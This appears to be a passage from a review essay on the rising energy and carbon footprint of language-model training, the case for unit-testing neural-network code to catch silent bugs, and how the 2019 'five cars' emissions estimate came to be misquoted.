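Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, examined whether more efficient technology had reduced the impact of training. They used Epoch AI's database of 897 notable models, which includes models that advanced the state of the art or had a large influence. They found enough information to estimate the impact of 234 models, 132 of which process language or speech.

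For 131 models, developers reported both the training time and the number of chips. For the other 103, Morand and colleagues calculated GPU-hours from the FLOPs, assuming the chips ran at 27 percent of their peak speed, the typical ratio among models with both kinds of data. They estimated emissions from the hardware's rated power, a PUE of 1.2 for recent runs and the average carbon intensity of the developer's country. Finally, they added a share of the emissions and metal use from making the servers.

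Energy use, carbon emissions and metal use all rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Chips became exponentially more efficient over the same period, but runs on more efficient chips tended to use more energy because the runs were so much larger. Morand and colleagues also simulated a rapid clean-up of the grid, in which carbon intensity fell by 25 percent every year from 2019. Each kilowatt-hour would have produced 82 percent less carbon by 2025 than in 2019, but the footprint of new models would still have risen.

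Their worked example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They estimate its training at 57 million GPU-hours, 32.8 GWh and 15,000 tons of CO2e, including 3,300 tons from manufacturing. By that estimate, training GPT-4 took about 25 times as much energy as training GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the GPT-3 figure uses measured power and the GPT-4 figure uses rated power, but this difference could explain only a small part of the gap.

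The study has some weaknesses. Release date explains only about a third of the variation in energy, since developers still publish small models alongside huge ones, and a list of notable models may not represent ordinary experiments. Its measure of software efficiency, FLOPs per parameter, doesn't account for how good the model is. A small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one with less total computation and still use more FLOPs per parameter. Epoch AI, which holds capability constant, estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same level. Software has therefore become much more efficient, as Patterson and colleagues expected, but developers of the largest models have evidently used the savings to train better ones.

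The forecast was about total emissions, whereas Morand and colleagues estimated the emissions of single runs. The total could in principle fall even as runs grew larger, if there were fewer of them, but the number of models in the database has grown too. Chip sales also suggest that the total is not falling. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 13.7-fold gain from chips in the Primer example is equivalent to 1.9 times a year. If chips kept improving that fast, the power needed by each quarter's new chips would still rise by about 30 percent a year, and most of those chips are added to others that are already running. However, many of them serve users, and we cannot tell from chip sales how much of the growth is for training.

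### The rebound effect

Morand and colleagues suspect a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when he observed that more efficient engines had increased coal consumption. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for a direct rebound: better efficiency and demand that responds to price.

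The strength of that response decides whether total energy falls or rises. Suppose the energy needed for a unit of computation falls by a factor of k and the price falls with it. If ε is the price elasticity of demand (how strongly use responds to a change in price), then, in a simple model where ε stays constant:

new total energy ÷ old total energy = k^(ε − 1)

If efficiency improves tenfold and elasticity is 0.5, use roughly triples and total energy falls by two-thirds. At an elasticity of 1, the rebound in use cancels the saving. At 1.3, use grows twentyfold and total energy doubles.

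A laboratory with a fixed computing budget has an elasticity of 1, since it buys ten times as much computation when the price falls to a tenth. Patterson and colleagues suggested that budgets had helped keep machine learning's share of energy use stable by encouraging careful use. But efficiency gains do not lower energy use when the budget is fixed, and these budgets have grown. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is only a rough guide to energy use, but growth that fast would outpace the improvement in chips.

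Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the rebound argument directly to Patterson and colleagues. They argue that a more efficient model does not imply lower overall consumption, and that the opposite is "highly plausible". As evidence of a direct rebound, they cite NVIDIA's shipment of 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even as chips and data centres became more efficient.

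They also describe indirect rebounds, in which efficiency in one product increases the use of another. For example, new AI features that run only on the latest phones give people a reason to replace phones that still work. Some effects on the wider economy may be good for the climate. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google accounted for almost 30 percent of the long-term power contracts that companies worldwide signed in 2020. Such contracts help to finance wind and solar plants that also supply other customers.

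The GPU figures show only that efficiency and sales rose together. Sales would also have risen if more useful models had led customers to want more computation, whatever the price. Neither Luccioni and colleagues nor Morand and colleagues estimate the elasticity, so it is unclear how much of the growth efficiency caused. The size of that effect determines whether better chips reduce energy use at all compared with a world without them, so it matters a great deal for policy. It matters less for the forecast, which fails if emissions keep rising for any reason.

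Luccioni and colleagues concede that similar alarms during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s proved false, because forecasters had poor data and underestimated gains in efficiency. They argue that AI need not follow the same course. So far they seem to be right. Morand and colleagues note that data centres grew for a long time without using much more energy, but that this period has ended.

### Google's energy and emissions in 2025

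Google is a useful test of the forecast because it recommends the four practices and follows them. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, consumed 44.0 TWh of energy in 2025, nearly three times Google's total for 2020. Google's data centres used 42 TWh of electricity, 38.4 percent more than in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026).

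These totals cover all the company's work, including search and video, and machine learning's share may have changed since 2021. But even if that share fell from 15 percent in 2020, the top of the old range, to 10 percent in 2025, the bottom, machine learning's energy use would have grown from 2.3 TWh to 4.4 TWh. It has therefore almost certainly grown a lot, though the figures do not separate training from inference.

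The energy and price of a single result fell steeply in the same period. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes Google's statement that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold within a year, and the carbon emissions 44-fold. David Roodman and Lynette Bye estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) that the price of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. Estimates for individual tests vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

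Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are an imperfect measure of energy use, and figures for the median prompt leave out the long tasks that use the most energy. Still, the evidence that the energy needed for each result is falling is about as strong as the evidence that total energy use is growing. Both can be true because people are asking for more results and harder ones. A laboratory's electricity bill can double even if this year's model does last year's work with a tenth of the energy.

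Alphabet's purchased energy caused 15.1 million tons of CO2e in 2025 when counted at the average carbon intensity of the local grids, but 2.8 million after credit for clean-energy contracts. Suppliers and other indirect sources added 15.9 million tons. Google's chief sustainability officer says in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) that emissions from operations fell by 2 percent after clean-energy purchases, although electricity demand rose by 37 percent. Supply-chain emissions grew by 25 percent.

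Google's total emissions rose by 18 percent according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, and by 16 percent according to Holmberg (2026) in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*. The two reports may use different totals, since Google also publishes a narrower one for its climate goals. ESG Dive reports that the narrower total excludes certain purchases of food and other goods. Holmberg also reports a strong increase at Amazon. Luccioni and colleagues note that Microsoft had earlier reported a 29 percent rise since 2020.

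### Clean energy and the benefits of use

The 2 percent fall in operational emissions is the best evidence for the forecast, which was about carbon rather than energy. If clean-energy contracts can grow as fast as demand, the carbon footprint could shrink even as energy use rises. However, the fall depends on annual matching of clean-energy purchases to electricity use, which Patterson and colleagues deliberately left out of their own figures.

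Measured hour by hour, Google's electricity was 67 percent carbon-free in 2020, and S&P Global gives 66 percent for Google's data centres in 2024 and 65 percent in 2025. Because consumption rose so much, the electricity that was not carbon-free grew from about 10 TWh to 15 TWh in 2025. Google had aimed for 100 percent carbon-free electricity by 2030. Brandt writes that the company is building AI infrastructure faster than the grid is getting cleaner, and blames delays that include long waits for grid connections.

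The same accounts show a limit to the savings from location. Dividing Alphabet's 15.1 million tons by its energy consumption gives about 0.34 kg per kWh, not far below the American average of 0.429 in 2020. Moving a single training job to the cleanest site can cut its emissions five- or tenfold, but a company with 42 TWh of demand has to build in many places, including some with dirty grids, so its average before purchases stays close to everyone else's.

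Contracts also do nothing about local effects or manufacturing. Alphabet's operations consumed 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres) of water in 2025. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's water and electricity use were both the highest ever. Patterson and colleagues expected manufacturing to become a bigger climate problem than the electricity for training, though they included phones and personal computers as well as servers. Alphabet's capital goods, mainly servers and buildings, and the use of its products together caused 9 million tons of emissions in 2025, three times its operational emissions after purchases. Manufacturing made up a median of 23 percent of the carbon from the training runs that Morand and colleagues studied. They found that producing newer chips causes more emissions than producing older ones, so frequent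 upgrades save electricity but shift some of the emissions to the factory.

Another reply is that AI prevents more emissions than it causes. Brandt estimates that nine Google products helped users cut 41 million tons of emissions in 2025, about three times the company's own emissions by the narrower total. The products include thermostats that learn a household's habits, maps that suggest routes with lower fuel use, and tools for siting solar panels. None of the nine is a general-purpose language model, so the estimate is of little use for judging NLP research. Luccioni and colleagues consider most claims of a net benefit hypothetical, and note that companies leave harmful uses out of the calculation. They cite an estimate by Microsoft employees that one contract to help Exxon Mobil extract oil could add several times as much carbon as Microsoft planned to remove that year.

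Brandt also credits efficiency and clean energy with avoiding 58 million tons in 2025, and estimates that Google's footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. This assumes that Google would have done the same computing on less efficient machines, which seems unlikely because it would have cost far more. Some of the 58 million tons come from computing that Google does only because it became cheap.

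The forecast runs to the end of the decade, and it assumed that the whole field would adopt the four practices. Nobody can check the forecast directly, because no one publishes the total emissions from training. But the largest developers already use specialised chips in efficient data centres, and their energy use is still climbing. A plateau before 2030 now looks unlikely without either much faster growth in clean power or a slowdown in spending on computation.

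The four practices are still good advice for someone planning an experiment. Moving a run from the average American grid to a site like the one in Oklahoma would cut its operational emissions by about 80 percent without changing the result. But none of them reduces the number of runs. An experiment that fails because of a programming error wastes less energy on a better chip, but the researcher still has to run it again.

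## The case for testing code before spending compute

Some programming errors stop a run within minutes and waste little energy. Others, called silent bugs, let the run finish but make its results wrong. The energy for the whole run is then wasted, and the researcher may never learn that it needs repeating. Unit tests, which are short automatic checks that one piece of code does what it should, can find some of these errors before training starts. Many of these tests take only seconds on a small, untrained network.

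### Why mistakes stay hidden

Errors are harder to notice in neural-network code than in a payroll program, because training adjusts the parameters to whatever the code does, including its mistakes. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, describes a program that mirrors pictures to create more training data but leaves the labels unchanged. The network can learn to recognise the mirrored pictures and reverse its answers for them, so it still works fairly well. In another example, the programmer means to limit the size of the gradients, which determine how far each parameter moves, but limits the loss (the measure of error) instead. Training then ignores the examples that the model gets most wrong.

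The final score rarely reveals coding errors, because nobody knows in advance what a new model would score with correct code. *TTrace* (2025), a study of training across many chips, warns that programs with silent bugs can also produce loss curves similar to those of correct programs. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five recent models. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those occurred in runs that had passed checks for stable training.

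Tests also lack a general definition of a correct result. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that what counts as correct depends on the function, its input and the context. Researchers can instead test properties that correct code must have whatever the parameter values. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) groups these properties by whether they should hold before, during or after training.

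### Eight inexpensive tests

The simplest test passes a small batch through the model and checks the shape of the output. For four sentences of ten words and a vocabulary of 32,000, a language model should return a 4 × 10 × 32,000 array. A different shape usually means the layers are connected wrongly. Microsoft's *Testing Data Science and MLOps Code*, a guide for engineers, recommends this test to avoid spending hours training a badly configured model. But the test misses errors that leave the shape unchanged. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of certain matrices in all 32 of the model's experts. The matrices were square, so every shape still matched.

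The loss at the start of training does reveal that error. Wen and colleagues measured 17.08, where a correct load gives 1.48. The loss then fell as usual. For an untrained model, the researcher can calculate the expected value. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right word. Before training, a model should give each of the V words in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V, so:

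starting loss ≈ −ln(1/V) = ln(V)

For a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the expected starting loss is 10.4. A much higher value suggests that the initial parameters make the model confident for no reason, or that the code sums the losses over all the words instead of averaging them. Summing over 512 words would give a starting loss of about 5,300. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library of 18 checks for PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. Gwardys tested existing models and found that two families of image classifiers started at two to six times the expected loss because of their default settings.

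Another test records all the parameters, runs one training step and checks that each parameter has changed. A parameter that hasn't changed may belong to a layer that the code defines but never uses. Or someone may have replaced a layer after creating the optimiser, the part of the program that updates parameters, so that the optimiser still updates the old layer. In one of Amazon's cases, the program stored parameters at low precision and used a very small learning rate. Rounding cancelled the update for 92 percent of the sampled parameters that should have changed, while the loss looked normal. The test also raises false alarms, since a layer that starts at zero can keep parts of the network from changing in the first step. Gwardys tried an older library built around this test on 191 unmodified models, and 24 percent of them failed.

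A model should also be able to memorise a handful of examples. Karpathy suggests training on as few as two until the loss reaches its minimum. If the loss stays high, the learning rate may be zero, or the loss may be disconnected from the parameters. *dropout overfit sanity check* (2026), a blog post about models that generate text, recommends about 1,000 realistic examples and at most 10,000 updates. It also recommends scoring text that the model generates by itself, because the program supplies the correct previous words during training, so a low loss can hide errors in prompt formatting or in the marker that ends an answer. This test is a short training run and takes more compute than the others, but 10,000 updates are only 5 percent of a run of 200,000.

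### Testing what each word can see

Most language models that generate text are causal, meaning each prediction can depend only on earlier words. Researchers can test this by changing a later word and checking that the earlier outputs stay the same.

In a toy model, numbers stand for words, and each output is the average of the inputs up to that position. The output at position 3 is the prediction for word 4. In the faulty version, an indexing error also includes the next input in each average. The test changes the last number from 8 to 20.

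| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, input 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Correct code, input 2, 4, 6, 20 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Faulty code, input 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty code, input 2, 4, 6, 20 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

With correct code, only the output at position 4 changes, but with faulty code the output at position 3 also changes, from 5 to 8, so the prediction for the fourth word depends on the fourth word itself. A real model with this bug would reach a very low training loss by copying the answer, then fail in use, when the next word does not exist yet. The researcher can run this test on an untrained model without knowing the right output, but has to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, because it would change the outputs even if the code were correct.

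Padding needs a similar test. Sentences in a batch differ in length, so the program fills up the shorter ones with dummy words and uses a mask to make the model ignore them. A sentence should give the same result alone as in a batch with a longer one, apart from rounding. Gwardys found three models in a widely used library from the company Hugging Face whose outputs did not depend on the mask, so padding changed their predictions. A related check is to replace one example in a batch and see whether the results for the others change. This exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier whose predictions for one picture depended on the other pictures in its batch.

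### Saving, reloading and rehearsing

Long runs often stop and restart from saved files. A test can save a model, reload it and check that every value matches, including the optimiser's state and the position in the training data. At Amazon, the optimiser for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count when training resumed. The loss then differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 percent, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 percent. Wen and colleagues fill every parameter with an invalid value before loading, so any parameter the program fails to load is easy to spot.

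The last test is a short run of the whole process, from reading the data to evaluating the saved model. It should include the longest examples, because these use the most memory. One of Amazon's runs, on data whose longest sequence had 67,877 tokens (words or pieces of words), ran out of memory at step 2. Of the 61 problems, 21 first appeared in complete but short training runs, but only one of those 21 was silent. To find silent bugs, the team mostly compared individual stages with an independent reference. One such comparison showed that a framework left out the end-of-reply token when training GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model did not learn when to stop.

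Gwardys measured how much such tests catch by inserting 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 models not used to develop the library, which produced 2,561 faulty versions.

| Method | Inserted bugs detected |
|---|---|
| The torchtest2 checks | 78% |
| Monitoring 100 steps of training | 48% |
| Checks from the older library | 40% |
| Memorising one batch | 22% |
| One training step that runs without an error | 0% |

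Testing whether a model could memorise one batch was a poor way to find bugs, because many bugs, such as an ignored mask, do not stop the loss from falling. The full set of checks took a median of one second per model on a laptop.

The 78 percent probably overstates how many real bugs the library would catch. Gwardys chose which kinds to insert, and all were bugs that a test of the model could in principle reveal. Two public collections contain a total of 27 real silent bugs, and the library could have caught only six of them. Most of the others were in the data preparation, the training loop or the software that coordinates many chips. Unit tests of the model therefore need to be combined with checks on the data and a rehearsal.

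### Padding bugs in six speech systems

The best-documented case in language research involves the Conformer, a neural network widely used to transcribe and translate speech. In *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay* (2024, first released in 2023 as *Reproducibility is Nothing without Correctness*), Papi, Gaido and colleagues examined six open-source Conformer codebases and found at least one of three padding bugs in each. One bug was in the layers that combine neighbouring moments of sound, another was in the step that shortens the input, and the third was in the numbers that represent position in the sequence. The team wrote a corrected version and compared it with versions containing the bugs, separately and together.

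They measured transcription by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred words of the correct text. They also varied the inference batch size, the number of recordings the finished model transcribes at once, because larger batches need more padding. The table includes CTC compression, which shortens the sequence inside the model to save time and memory.

| Word error rate at inference batch size | 1 | 10 | 100 |
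|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 10.52 | 10.52 | 10.52 |
| All three bugs | 11.32 | 14.25 | 54.56 |
| Correct code with compression | 10.64 | 10.64 | 10.64 |
| All three bugs with compression | 10.39 | 10.34 | 10.81 |

When the faulty model transcribes 100 recordings at once, it gets about half the words wrong, which anyone would notice. At batch size 1, its error rate is 11.32, compared with 10.52 for the correct code. There is no padding during transcription at that batch size, so the difference presumably comes from training with the bugs. A researcher who saw only the 11.32 would have little reason to suspect a bug, since earlier systems of another type had scored 15.6 and 26.61 on the same benchmark. Repeating the evaluation at the same batch size would not reveal the bugs, because the faulty code gives the same score every time. With only the position bug, the error rate at batch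 size 1 was 10.46, slightly better than with correct code, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Translation scores were just as hard to interpret. Papi and colleagues used BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, so higher is better. At batch size 1, the code with all three bugs scored 24.68 from English to German, and the correct code scored 24.67. From English to Spanish, the buggy code scored 28.57 and the correct code scored 30.34. Both of the buggy code's scores were still higher than those of all the earlier systems in the comparison.

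The bugs would also lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that compression makes transcription more accurate. In the faulty code, compression lowered the error rate significantly at every batch size, but in the correct code it raised the rate slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The difference arises because shorter sequences need less padding, so compression reduces the damage from the bugs. The results for translation into eight languages were similar, with an average gain from compression of 0.29 BLEU in the correct code and between 0.5 and 4.1 in the faulty code. The lowest error rate, 10.34, came from the faulty code with compression, so a team that chose its code by error rate would have kept the bugs.

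In this case the mistake might do little harm, because compression does save computation. But a technique that made training use more computation could also look useful only because it compensated for a bug. Other groups might then run many experiments to tune and extend it before anyone found the bug.

### Testing as a way to save energy

Papi and colleagues care mainly about whether findings are trustworthy, and their experiments measure accuracy rather than energy, but they also briefly make an environmental argument for testing. They write that manual experiments often use a lot of resources, while unit tests are generally light and involve no training. They conclude that writing tests would make NLP research more sustainable and help the move to Green AI, citing both Strubell and colleagues and Schwartz and colleagues. They do not estimate the saving, which depends on how much computation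 bugs waste.

The argument is plausible, but tests do not always reduce energy use. If a test finds a bug after the experiments are finished, researchers have a reason to rerun them. Correct code can also be slower, and the team's fix for the position bug makes training take longer. Tests save the most energy when researchers run them before the first compute-heavy experiment.

To make this easier, the team released pangoliNN, a Python package of tests for PyTorch networks. The first release checks that padding and batching do not change a module's output, and that later elements of a sequence do not affect earlier outputs. Researchers can use it to look for padding bugs like those in the Conformer without writing their own tests. The package does not include the other tests described above, such as those for starting loss or saved files.

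The team also proposes a code-quality checklist for conference submissions. Authors would report whether they tested their code, whether unit tests cover their assumptions about its behaviour, and whether they ran those tests on both the experimental and released versions. They would also report whether the tests run automatically after every change and whether at least one person reviewed each contribution. The checklist is voluntary and does not certify the code. The question about versions is useful because authors often tidy their code before release, and even a small change can break it.

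### How many projects have tests

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects and found that 68 percent had no unit tests. In a sample of 363 projects with tests, 56 percent had tests for fewer than 30 percent of their files. More than 70 percent of the tests dealt with layers or utility functions, while loss functions and optimisers were among the least tested parts.

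The true share of projects without tests may be higher than 68 percent. Wang and colleagues counted a project as having tests if "test" appeared in the name or path of a Python file, but researchers often give that name to scripts that measure a model's accuracy on test data. The sample includes only projects that use TensorFlow, an older alternative to PyTorch, and that accompany published papers.

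*Position* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025), an argument for stricter software engineering in research, surveyed 3,474 code repositories linked from papers at three large machine-learning conferences in 2024. Few had a test folder or tests that run automatically. At ICML, one of the three, 95 percent of the repositories had a file of basic instructions, but only 39 percent had either of the two standard files that list the other software needed to run the code. The survey probably missed some tests because it searched only for standard names in each repository's main folder. The error in *Beyond Accuracy* runs in the opposite direction, but both surveys suggest that testing is uncommon.

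In projects with tests, owners accepted 82.8 percent of proposed changes that included tests and 74.4 percent of those that did not. This is weak evidence that testing improves code, since careful programmers may both write tests and propose better changes.

### Objections to testing research code

Skipping tests saves time, and research groups compete to publish first. Wolter and Veeramacheneni concede that skipping them probably makes sense for small, short projects. But researchers tend to work in the same area for years and build each project on the code from the last, so they may have to work around the same bug repeatedly. An error in the evaluation code can invalidate an entire project. Papi and colleagues cite estimates that unit tests add 16 to 35 percent to the cost of developing software, and argue that the time saved on manual experiments makes up for it. Their argument is more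 convincing for code that a group will reuse than for a script it will run once.

Tests that run a neural network can also be slow and expensive, especially if they include training. Wolter and Veeramacheneni suggest concentrating on data preparation, because the code that computes gradients usually comes from large, carefully tested frameworks. The advice about data fits Amazon's experience, where 11 of the 32 silent problems were errors in the training text or in the choice of words to learn from. But they seem too confident in the frameworks. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) documents 77 reproducible silent bugs in TensorFlow, and 27 of Amazon's 61 problems were in software that the training frameworks depended on. Small models are also faster and cheaper to test. The torchtest2 checks take about six seconds on a language model with 91 million parameters.

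A harder problem, raised by Wolter and Veeramacheneni, is that neural networks often have no clearly defined correct output and their results can vary from run to run. Karpathy likewise calls their errors "very tricky to unit test". The tests for causality and padding need no correct answer because they compare a model with itself. Researchers can deal with variation by fixing the random numbers or allowing for measured noise. Wen and colleagues measure how much the gradients vary between repeated runs and between levels of numerical precision. They fail a part of the model only if its error exceeds four times the larger of these two variations, so smaller errors can still go undetected.

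A strict testing requirement might also backfire. Wolter and Veeramacheneni warn that a "mindless test crusade" could lead authors to withhold their code, and they accept that a theoretical paper may need none. They want reviewers to ask about testing but accept good reasons for skipping it. That seems right for a single small experiment, but the case for a firmer rule is stronger for shared code such as the six Conformer codebases, where one bug can affect every paper that builds on it.

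### Tests written by language models

Language models could reduce the work of writing tests. Deljouyi, Panichella and Zaidman (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models*, combine a language model with EvoSuite, a program that generates tests by repeatedly altering and recombining them and keeping those that reach more of the code. EvoSuite rarely generates the meaningful input needed to test language software. To test a function that reduces verbs to their basic form, for example, it would need to produce something like "gave_up" with the right grammatical label.

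LLMSuite combines EvoSuite with a language model. EvoSuite searches until 20 rounds pass without progress, then the language model writes new tests, looks for cases they miss and adds more. EvoSuite adds these to its collection and resumes searching. On 100 classes (units of code) from five Java language libraries, LLMSuite covered roughly 15 percent more of the code than EvoSuite alone and 36 percent more than a language model alone. Its mutation score, the share of deliberately inserted faults that the tests detect, was about 5 percent higher than EvoSuite's and 24.7 percentage points higher than the language model's.

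Tests from the language model alone often failed to compile or covered too little of the code. Newer models may do better, since Deljouyi and colleagues used models much older than the best ones available in late 2026. The libraries in their study perform tasks such as labelling parts of speech, so the results are also weak evidence about code that trains neural networks. High coverage also does not guarantee that a test checks for the right answer. If a model derives the expected output from faulty code, the test can pass because of the bug.

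Amazon's system limits this risk by separating the choice of tests from the rules for passing them. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, plans the tests, runs them and looks for the causes of failures, but it cannot change the pass rules within a given version of the system. The reference results come from outside the code under test. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer approves the plan and confirms every problem.

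Agents without such a procedure may not test at all. *dropout overfit sanity check* reports that agents skip the memorisation test at least as readily as people do. When a model had a near-zero loss but generated poor text, they tended to redesign the training method before trying a simpler fix, which in both of the post's cases was adding a little dropout. This is one developer's experience, but an agent that can launch training runs by itself can repeat a mistake in untested code many times before anyone looks at the results.

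## How far off the best-known 2019 estimate was

Many arguments about the environmental impact of NLP research rely on a 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that an automated search for a better translation model had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tons) of CO2e, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel. Google, which had run the search, later put the figure at 3.2 tons. Separately, many readers mistook the 284 tons for the emissions from training a single model.

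### The estimates of 2019

Strubell and colleagues gave emissions in pounds. The table converts them to kilograms.

| Computation | GPUs | Hours | Energy (kWh) | Emissions (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (base), one run | 8 | 12 | 27 | 12 |
| Transformer (big), one run | 8 | 84 | 201 | 87 |
| ELMo, one run | 3 | 336 | 275 | 119 |
| BERT-base, one run | 64 | 79 | 1,507 | 652 |
| All 4,789 jobs for the team's own sentence-analysis model | about 58 | 4,128 | 82,252 | 35,593 |
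| Architecture search | 8 | 274,120 | 656,347 | 284,019 |

ELMo and BERT are language models from 2018 that other researchers adapt to their own tasks. The team also studied GPT-2 but gave no emissions figure for it, because OpenAI trained it on Google's TPU chips and the team found no public information on how much power those chips drew.

A neural architecture search trains many candidate designs and keeps the ones that perform best. The search in *The Evolved Transformer* (So et al., 2019) started from the Transformer and tried about 15,000 variants on English-German translation. It trained each variant briefly and continued only with those that did well enough, dropping more than 13,000 after the first short run. The search took 979 million training steps. It would have taken 3.6 billion if every variant had received as many steps as the best ones.

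Strubell and colleagues had to turn those steps into hours. They used the published speed of Transformer (big), which takes 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs, or about a second per step. They then applied their measured power, an average PUE and the carbon intensity of the American grid:

979,000,000 steps × 0.00028 hours per step ≈ 274,000 hours

274,000 hours × 1,515 W × 1.58 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 656,000 kWh

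656,000 kWh × 0.433 kg per kWh ≈ 284,000 kg

One eight-GPU machine would need 31 years for this.

### Google's correction

Patterson and colleagues, whose 2021 team included all three developers of the search, recalculated its emissions from Google's own data. They found that each step needed far less computation than assumed in the 2019 estimate. The developers had searched with a proxy task, a smaller version of the real problem, and enlarged only the winning designs. During the search, they used the base Transformer instead of the big one, and batches an eighth as large.

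| Change to the estimate | Divides emissions by | Emissions left (tons CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 2019 figure) | | 284 |
| Smaller batches | 8 | 35.5 |
| Smaller model | 2.3 | 15.2 |
| TPU v2 chips instead of P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Georgia's grid instead of the American average | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The smaller batches and smaller model together account for a factor of 18.7. The chips and the data center account for another factor of 4.7, which Patterson and colleagues round to 5. Multiplying 18.7 by 4.7 gives a total factor of about 88.

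Clean electricity did not contribute to the gap between the estimate and the actual emissions. The search ran in Georgia, where the grid was about as carbon-intensive as the American average and Google's energy purchases did not lower the figure. In a podcast by Bender and Hanna (2023), *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, the researcher Sasha Luccioni suggested comparing energy rather than carbon, since companies often respond to such estimates by pointing to their renewable power. The energy figures, 656 MWh and 7.5 MWh, also differ by a factor of 88.

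The 3.2 tons covers the electricity for 200 chips over 6.8 days. It leaves out manufacturing and any earlier trials of the search.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had meanwhile halved their own estimate of the search's emissions, to 142 tons, in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020), because Amazon's cloud service now reported that half its electricity was renewable. They did not change their energy estimate, so the error in the amount of computation remained.

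The 2019 paper itself contained a clue to that error. Its full table of results has a second row for the search, calculated for TPUs, with 32,623 chip-hours, almost exactly what Google's search took. The GPU row implies 2.2 million chip-hours, 67 times as many, although a TPU v2 runs Transformer (big) only 4.3 times as fast as a P100. Strubell and colleagues had based the TPU row on the small model and the GPU row on the big one. The price they quoted for the search, about $150,000, matches the TPU row, but they could calculate emissions only for the GPU row because they had no figure for the TPU's power draw. With the 208 W per chip that Google later measured, their method would have given emissions of 4.6 tons for the TPU row.

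### How a search became "training a model"

Developers run a search once and can then train the resulting design as often as they like. Patterson and colleagues compare the search to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer, where nobody would count the energy used for the design again for every bulb. In their 2022 paper, they report that training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 120 TPU-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kg. As an estimate of the emissions from training that model, 284 tons is therefore about 120,000 times too high. Part of the gap arises because the 2.4 kg includes credit for wind power that Google had bought in Iowa. Without the credit, the run emits 14.3 kg and the factor is about 20,000.

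The layout of the 2019 paper probably encouraged the mistake. Its opening table lists the architecture search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", directly below Transformer (big). *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the 2019 paper's authors posted a table with the estimate on Twitter, where many people shared it, and that news outlets then picked it up. A headline in MIT Technology Review (2019) compared the emissions from training a single AI model to those of five cars. But the article itself explained that the high figure came from architecture search and that the highest emissions without it were about 1,400 pounds, for BERT.

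Later writers mostly repeated the headline. *It takes a lot of energy for machines to learn*, published in The Conversation in December 2020, applied the five-car comparison to "training an AI model" in general. Patterson and colleagues name two research papers, from 2020 and 2021, that treated the figure for the search as the figure for training the Evolved Transformer. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, criticised the headlines for focusing on such a narrow case, but also described the 626,155 pounds as the emissions from training the model. In *A history of the data center panic*, the commentator Andy Masley places the 2019 headline at the start of the public alarm over data centres.

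The claim was still circulating in 2025. Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News that April for articles on ChatGPT's energy consumption, and 9 of the 100 articles they examined repeated that training a large language model emits as much as five cars. *ML-EcoLyzer*, a November 2025 paper by Miñoza, Laylo and colleagues (2026), attributes emissions of "over 284,000 kg" to tuning BERT-large. Strubell and colleagues never estimated emissions for BERT-large, because it needed more memory than their GPUs had. Their figure for the smaller BERT-base was 652 kg. The same paragraph of *ML-EcoLyzer* cites the 2021 paper that contains the correction, as the source of a formula for carbon emissions.

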